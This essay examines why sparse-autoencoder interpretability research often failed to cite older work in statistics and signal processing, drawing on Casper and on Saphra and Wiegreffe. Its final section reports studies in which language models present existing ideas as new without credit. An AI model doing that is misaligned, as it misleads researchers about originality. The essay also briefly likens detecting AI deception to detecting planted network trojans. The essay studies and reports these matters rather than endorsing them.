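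The defence works fairly well for superposition, because the new framing led Elhage and colleagues to ask when training makes features overlap. The term "feature suppression" is harder to defend, because statisticians already had a name for the bias and several remedies for it. The new name may have drawn attention to the problem, but citing Tibshirani would also have pointed readers to the remedies.

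Researchers can get most of the benefits of restating an idea while still citing its source. Costa and colleagues credited a 1993 paper for matching pursuit and used the method to show that ordinary SAE encoders may favour nearly perpendicular atoms. Practice in solving problems independently is the one benefit that may depend on not reading the older work first. Even then, researchers can search for earlier solutions before they publish, as the Conjecture group probably did in 2022.

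## How the citation gaps arose

Interpretability researchers openly borrowed the idea of dictionary learning but often did not cite more specific results from statistics and signal processing. The archetypal SAE paper, for example, does not cite earlier relaxations of archetypal analysis where it introduces its own, and it cites no work on coresets. Two accounts of the field offer explanations for such omissions. Casper, in a 2023 essay on renamed ideas, blames a small community's isolation from the rest of machine learning. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes how two groups came to study language models separately. Both accounts are mostly about deep learning and language processing, so it is unclear how well they explain the missing citations to signal processing.

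### Two communities studying language models

Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, in a series of articles on image classifiers. Most interpretability research in computer vision at the time relied on saliency maps, and Olah wanted a name that distinguished the new work from them. Saphra and Wiegreffe agree that the approach was new in computer vision.

In 2021, the researchers behind that series turned to language models, where they had more predecessors. Language-processing researchers had been studying neurons, attention and probes since about 2016. They had run an interpretability workshop, BlackboxNLP, since 2018, and their main conference, ACL, had added an interpretability track in 2020. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the newcomers continued this work without engaging with the people already doing it. Machine learning researchers generally paid less attention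 to language than to images at the time. Saphra found that papers at ICML 2020, a leading machine learning conference, were over three times as likely to cite the main computer vision conference as any ACL conference.

Credit sometimes went to the wrong paper. Activation patching replaces some of a network's activations with those from another input to see which ones affect the output. A popular 2022 guide to mechanistic interpretability attributed the technique to a paper from that year, but Saphra and Wiegreffe trace it to two papers from 2020. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues did cite one of the 2020 papers when they used the technique in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023).

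Saphra and Wiegreffe assign papers to communities by the lead authors' backgrounds and professional networks, not by method. Their finding that the communities are socially separate therefore follows partly from their definition. Their evidence about where people published and what newcomers read does not have this problem.

### New words for related ideas

Casper's main example of renaming is the vocabulary for neurons and representations that mix several things. *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, a 2025 essay that treats interpretability as a branch of computational neuroscience, adds another term from that field.

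| Term | Early use | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed coding | Thorpe, 1989 | Dense codes that can represent more concepts than they have dimensions |
| Mixed selectivity | Neuroscience, possibly from 1998 | Neurons that respond to several different things |
| Entanglement | Bengio and colleagues, 2012 | Representations that mix the separate factors behind the data |
| Superposition (of word meanings) | Arora and colleagues, 2016 | A word's embedding is a sum of vectors for its meanings |
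| Polysemanticity | Olah and colleagues, 2020 | One neuron responds to unrelated inputs |
| Superposition (of features) | Elhage and colleagues, 2022 | A network stores more features than it has dimensions |

Entanglement and superposition overlap but are not equivalent. Suppose a network stores two features in two neurons, along the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Both neurons respond to both features, so the representation is entangled, but there is no superposition because the directions are perpendicular. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees would give each feature its own neuron. If the two neurons stored three features, no rotation could give each feature its own neuron. Bricken and colleagues draw the same distinction, noting that research on disentanglement usually looks for as many factors as there are dimensions, while superposition involves more factors than dimensions. Casper's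 claim that the two literatures study the same problem is therefore too strong, though they share many concerns.

Keyword searches for a new term can still miss older work. A search for "polysemanticity", for example, would find few neuroscience papers on mixed selectivity. The 2025 essay suggests that a gap like this mattered, because polysemantic neurons surprised interpretability researchers although neuroscientists already knew the idea.

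Differences in vocabulary explain much less of the citation gap in sparse coding. Bricken and colleagues put "dictionary learning" in the title of their paper and describe superposition as "mathematically identical to the classic problem of dictionary learning", so from the start, readers had the right term to search for the older literature.

Having the right term did not always lead people to the older result, either. The 2025 essay traces sparse dictionary learning back to Olshausen and Field, but it lists "shrinkage", the term statisticians use, among the anomalies that sparse dictionary learning introduced, and cites only papers from 2024 for it. The essay is informal and not a literature review, but it suggests that interpretability researchers knew the neuroscience side of sparse coding better than the statistics side.

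### Forums and company websites

Until mid-2023, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, mechanistic interpretability researchers shared most of their work on the LessWrong and Alignment Forum websites, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some people in AI safety argued against publishing more widely because they feared it would speed up the development of dangerous AI. Many natural language processing researchers therefore did not know this community was growing. Their absence from the forums may have looked like a lack of interest.

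Forum posts aren't peer reviewed, so nobody has to check their references before they appear. Readers can point out missing work afterwards. One commented under Casper's essay that causal scrubbing, a method for testing explanations of how a network works, resembled earlier research by Geiger, Icard and Potts. One of the method's developers replied that they had known this research well before they wrote their post and considered it importantly different, but had forgotten to cite it. They hoped to correct the omission in a formal paper.

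In this case, the researchers knew the older work but didn't cite it because they published informally. Anyone judging only from the reference list would have wrongly concluded that they hadn't read it.

Much of the early SAE work also appeared informally. The Conjecture group's post and the feature suppression report appeared on the Alignment Forum, while Bricken and colleagues published on Anthropic's own site. Some of this work still drew on earlier scholarship or was checked independently. The Conjecture post cites a textbook proof that supports its method. Bricken (2025) reprints the Anthropic paper in a doctoral thesis, *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks*, and reports that the paper went through independent review and replication.

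### Newcomers and what they read

Many interpretability researchers came to the field from outside language processing, and some from outside machine learning. Saphra and Wiegreffe identify MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, as a key entry point since 2021. Cunningham and colleagues are an example, since they list MATS among the affiliations in their paper and thank the programme for its help.

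But researchers from other fields can also bring in older knowledge. Bricken's doctorate was in systems biology, with a thesis on sparsity in brains and artificial networks. One chapter shows that training a network on noisy images makes its units sparse and gives them receptive fields like those in the visual cortex, and compares these with Olshausen and Field's results. According to the contribution statement of the 2023 Anthropic paper, Bricken first implemented SAEs for the project and argued for using them. A newcomer from biology may therefore have been better prepared for sparse coding than a typical machine learning researcher.

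A neuroscientist who commented on the 2025 essay suggested a reason for this. Ideas about distributed and overlapping representations date from when AI, psychology and neuroscience were more closely connected. The commenter's impression was that computer science departments mostly set these ideas aside until recently, while neuroscientists kept working on them. The commenter also doubted that much of the neuroscience from 1990 to 2020 had contributed to current interpretability research.

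Reading lists may also have narrowed what newcomers saw. Saphra and Wiegreffe found that popular tutorials and guides often begin their coverage of language models in 2021 or 2022. Starting that late would hide most earlier work on probes and neurons. Sparse coding would be easier to find, because a list that starts in 2022 would probably include *Toy Models of Superposition*, which discusses sparse coding and compressed sensing. Readers could then follow its references to Olshausen and Field.

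However, that route leads only to the founding papers, not to the specific results that would have been most useful. A student who learned from it that SAEs belong to the sparse coding tradition would still not know that the L1 penalty makes strengths too small, or that ICA researchers had developed ways to compare runs.

Casper also reports often hearing researchers advise junior colleagues to start projects instead of spending much time reading. This is one person's recollection, and nobody seems to have measured how common the advice was or whether people followed it. But it would have been tempting in early SAE research. Cunningham and colleagues could train an SAE in under an hour on a single graphics processor. Finding a relevant theorem, learning its notation and checking its assumptions could easily take longer, and as earlier sections showed, many of the theorems guarantee little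 at the scale of a language model.

### Separate conferences and journals

Mechanistic interpretability researchers have tended to prefer general machine learning conferences and have set up their own workshops. The founders of BlackboxNLP tried to attract them to language-processing venues with public invitations and a panel discussion in 2023, but had limited success. One deterrent was ACL's restrictions on preprints, which it has since removed.

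Researchers who followed only machine learning conferences would have missed these papers when they came out. Mallat and Zhang's matching pursuit and the K-SVD algorithm both appeared in the *IEEE Transactions on Signal Processing*. Tibshirani published the lasso in a statistics journal, Cutler and Breiman published archetypal analysis in *Technometrics*, and Olshausen and Field's 1997 paper appeared in *Vision Research*.

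Separate conferences made the older literature easier to miss, but some people worked in both fields. Olshausen and Yann LeCun co-wrote the 2021 paper by Yun and colleagues that applied dictionary learning to a transformer. LeCun had developed LISTA with Gregor in 2010. Both of the main SAE papers of 2023 cite the 2021 paper, so interpretability researchers had a recent paper by two people who knew the older methods well.

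### Objections to Casper's account

Several people who replied to Casper agreed with his diagnosis. One saw the same pattern in research on how AI systems could learn human values, and another saw it in research on causality. These replies show that the complaint was widely shared, but not how often researchers duplicated earlier work.

The most substantial objection came from a respondent who argued that almost any paper can be accused of missing citations. It is a running joke in academia, the respondent said, that someone always complains that a paper left out their favourite work. With hindsight, a determined critic can find an earlier version of nearly any idea. The respondent also distinguished ordinary differences in vocabulary within a research community from isolation that wastes effort, and thought much of Casper's evidence was consistent with harmless differences in vocabulary.

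Casper replied that the missing citations mattered less than the redundant work that followed from the early papers on polysemanticity. Casper also thought that Olah and colleagues probably knew about the research on entanglement when they wrote those papers, and that *Toy Models of Superposition* discussed related work much more thoroughly.

Other respondents objected to particular comparisons. Casper had described detecting AI deception as almost the same technical problem as detecting trojans, hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a network to be triggered by a particular cue. One critic replied that deception is a much fuzzier category because it depends on how a system reasons and does not always produce unusual behaviour. Another agreed that interpretability has something in common with program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs, but thought "reinventing" was far too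 strong a word.

One of Casper's examples comes closer to naming a specific precedent. In 2022, Anthropic researchers proposed an activation function that makes the neurons in a layer compete, hoping to make each one easier to interpret. Casper pointed out that competition between neurons was an old technique, and that AlexNet, a famous image classifier from 2012, had already used a form of it. The Anthropic paper barely discussed such precedents. But the researchers tested the idea on language models and for a different purpose, so even in this case the older work did not contain the whole result.

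Naming precedents for sparse coding, such as Tibshirani's work on shrinkage and the older relaxations of archetypal analysis, is easier than answering the objection that most papers omit some prior work. Answering that objection requires comparing interpretability papers with papers from other fields.

### Checking the references

A small audit can test whether the general explanations fit signal processing. It covers seven older works or pairs of authors: Mallat and Zhang on matching pursuit, Cutler and Breiman on archetypal analysis, Tibshirani on the lasso, Olshausen and Field on sparse coding, Hyvärinen on FastICA, K-SVD, and Spielman, Wang and Wright on exact recovery. The sample is hand-picked, so it cannot provide an estimate of how often interpretability researchers overlook older results.

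Cunningham and colleagues cite one of the seven, Olshausen and Field. The gap is smaller than it looks, because some of the other six had little bearing on their paper. They did not use archetypal analysis, and the theorem of Spielman and colleagues covers only dictionaries with as many atoms as dimensions. Matching pursuit and K-SVD would have been useful alternatives to an SAE, but an SAE can be explained without them. The most important omissions are Tibshirani, because the SAEs used an L1 penalty, and Hyvärinen, because ICA was one of the paper's baselines.

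Ignorance of ICA cannot explain the second omission. ICA produced the most interpretable directions of the alternatives Cunningham and colleagues tested, and they explain why in an appendix. Interference from many other features should look roughly Gaussian, so real features should stand out as non-Gaussian, which is what ICA looks for. They also cite a 2019 paper showing that finding a sparse overcomplete dictionary can be turned into finding directions with large fourth powers. They therefore understood the connection between ICA and sparse coding well, but cited no ICA paper for it.

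The paper cites the Conjecture post and a 2022 textbook by Wright and Ma for the claim that an L1 penalty can recover the true features. Wright also co-wrote the paper that proved the exact recovery theorem in the audit, but that paper is not cited. The text also does not state the conditions for recovery, such as low coherence or sufficiently sparse codes. Citing the original theorems would not alone have fixed this omission.

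The next table shows how interpretability papers used the older works they cite. A paper may also cite older works missing from its row.

| Interpretability paper | Older work | How the paper uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | Olshausen and Field | To identify the problem as sparse dictionary learning |
| Bricken and colleagues | Olshausen and Field | To identify the problem as sparse dictionary learning |
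| Bricken and colleagues | K-SVD | As an example of the established methods |
| Gao and colleagues | Tibshirani | To explain shrinkage |
| Gao and colleagues | K-SVD | To re-estimate strengths while keeping the same active atoms |
| Fel and colleagues | Cutler and Breiman | To constrain the atoms |
| Costa and colleagues | Mallat and Zhang | As the encoder, with its convergence proofs |
| Liu and Han | Hyvärinen | As the main algorithm |

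The earliest SAE papers cited older work mostly to say what kind of problem they were solving, whereas the later papers in the table took specific algorithms and results from it. Part of this pattern comes from the choice of papers, since a paper about ICA or archetypal analysis will cite its source. But the pattern also fits the history of the field, in which researchers knew from the beginning that they were doing dictionary learning and turned to particular older results when SAEs ran into problems. Valentin and colleagues, for example, cite both K-SVD and Bricken and colleagues when presenting their faster version of K-SVD.

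A paper can also cite a work without recognizing everything useful in it. Bricken and colleagues cite K-SVD, which replaced little-used atoms much as they restart dead ones. But they relate this step to the lottery ticket hypothesis rather than to K-SVD. That hypothesis holds that large networks train well because some of their random starting weights happen to be good. An audit that only checked for the K-SVD citation would miss this gap.

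### Why scientists often repeat each other

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that it is normal for several people to make the same discovery independently. He and Elinor Barber had examined 264 such cases, 179 with two discoverers and the rest with more. Researchers with the same problems and tools tend to find the same answers, so a rediscovery is not in itself evidence of poor scholarship.

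At least twice in SAE research, two groups reported similar findings at about the same time. Cunningham's group and Bricken's group developed closely related methods in parallel and published similar results within weeks of each other. According to the 2025 essay, two groups reported shrinkage in SAEs in early 2024. Anyone who trained an SAE with an L1 penalty and measured its activation strengths carefully could have noticed the shrinkage.

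Merton's argument explains why several groups noticed shrinkage at about the same time. It is less helpful in explaining why researchers who used the penalty had not already learned about shrinkage, its best-known side effect, even though textbooks already covered it.

Merton also described "obliteration by incorporation", in which an idea becomes so familiar that people stop citing its source. Few papers that use calculus cite Newton or Leibniz. If this explained the missing citations, we would expect interpretability papers to use well-known methods by name without citing a source.

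Familiarity may explain why Cunningham and colleagues use independent component analysis (ICA) and principal component analysis as baselines without citing the inventors of either method. Bricken and colleagues likewise call compressed sensing a "famous and well-studied problem" without citing a paper at that point. But Cunningham and colleagues are not consistent, since they cite a 1975 paper for the ReLU, which is at least as familiar to their readers as ICA.

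Obliteration does not explain the citation gap for feature suppression, because an idea that everyone knows usually keeps its familiar name. The new name suggests that the people who introduced it either did not know the old one or did not think it applied. It also makes the earlier work harder to find. A reader can easily look up "ICA" without a citation, but has no obvious way to get from "feature suppression" to the lasso literature.

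### A general preference for recent papers

Researchers in language processing cite mostly recent work, whether or not they study interpretability. In 2023, Singh and colleagues examined more than 70,000 papers in the field and found that about 62% of the works cited were from the five years before the citing paper, and about 17% were more than ten years old. The range of ages among cited works widened until 2014 and then narrowed.

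In 2024, Wahle and colleagues extended the comparison to 20 fields and about 240 million papers. Papers in many fields had started citing newer work, but the change was greatest in natural language processing, where the average age of citations had fallen 12.8% from its peak, compared with 5.5% in machine learning. The growing number of new papers did not fully explain the decline.

Cunningham and colleagues' paper has 28 references, of which 24 date from 2018 or later and four are more than ten years old. Four is close to the average for language processing, which would be about five in a list of that length. The list is more unusual in having nothing published between 2007 and 2017, when many of the results discussed earlier appeared, including LISTA, stability selection and the theorems of Hillar and Sommer.

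This reference list suggests that the gap may come more from a general preference for recent work than from interpretability researchers being unusually isolated, though one list cannot establish a pattern. The list also fits the objection to Casper that almost any paper leaves out relevant sources. A better test would compare SAE papers with other machine learning papers of the same year and length, and count only older works that contain a result each paper needed.

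Recency does not fully explain the gaps, because Gao and colleagues published in the same period and used Tibshirani, K-SVD and other older work in detail. The difference may be who was on each team, which would also fit Bricken's background in neuroscience. A research group needs at least one member who knows the older literature well enough to recognize a familiar problem.

### What AI search finds and what it copies

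Language models can now do part of this job, because they can match ideas that different fields describe in different words. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website that tracks these problems, explained that "open" on the site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions in existing papers that Bloom had missed, rather than solving the problems itself.

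In early 2026, Feng and colleagues did a more systematic study, using Google's Gemini to examine 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open. They resolved 13, five with apparently new solutions and eight by finding solutions already in the literature. They concluded that these problems had remained open more because of obscurity than difficulty. They also warned of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces an argument from its training data and presents it as new. Checking whether a solution was new was difficult even with experts involved.

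Gupta and Pruthi found evidence of such copying in 2025. They asked 13 experts to look for earlier work that resembled 50 AI-written research proposals and papers. The experts judged that 24% of the documents either paraphrased the methods of existing work or borrowed substantially from it, and the researchers whose work had been copied confirmed these cases. The AI-written documents did not credit their sources, and automated plagiarism detectors missed the copying. The models used are now well out of date, so the 24% figure may not apply to current systems.

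Language models can recognize an idea in different words, so they can help researchers find a forgotten source, but they can also reword an old idea in a way that hides its origin. The result depends largely on what the researcher asks. A researcher who asks a model to correct feature activations that are too low in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) may receive a version of the relaxed lasso without a mention of its source. Asking which older methods have the same bias is much more likely to lead the researcher to Tibshirani's work on the lasso.

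Erdős problems are also easier to search for than most interpretability claims because they are stated exactly, so an expert can check whether an old proof answers the question. The claim that SAEs trained with an L1 penalty underestimate how strongly features activate is precise enough for a similar search, but "neurons are polysemantic" is too vague because its meaning depends on what counts as a separate feature. A model used for the search could easily return mixed selectivity, entanglement and distributed coding as if they were the same thing.
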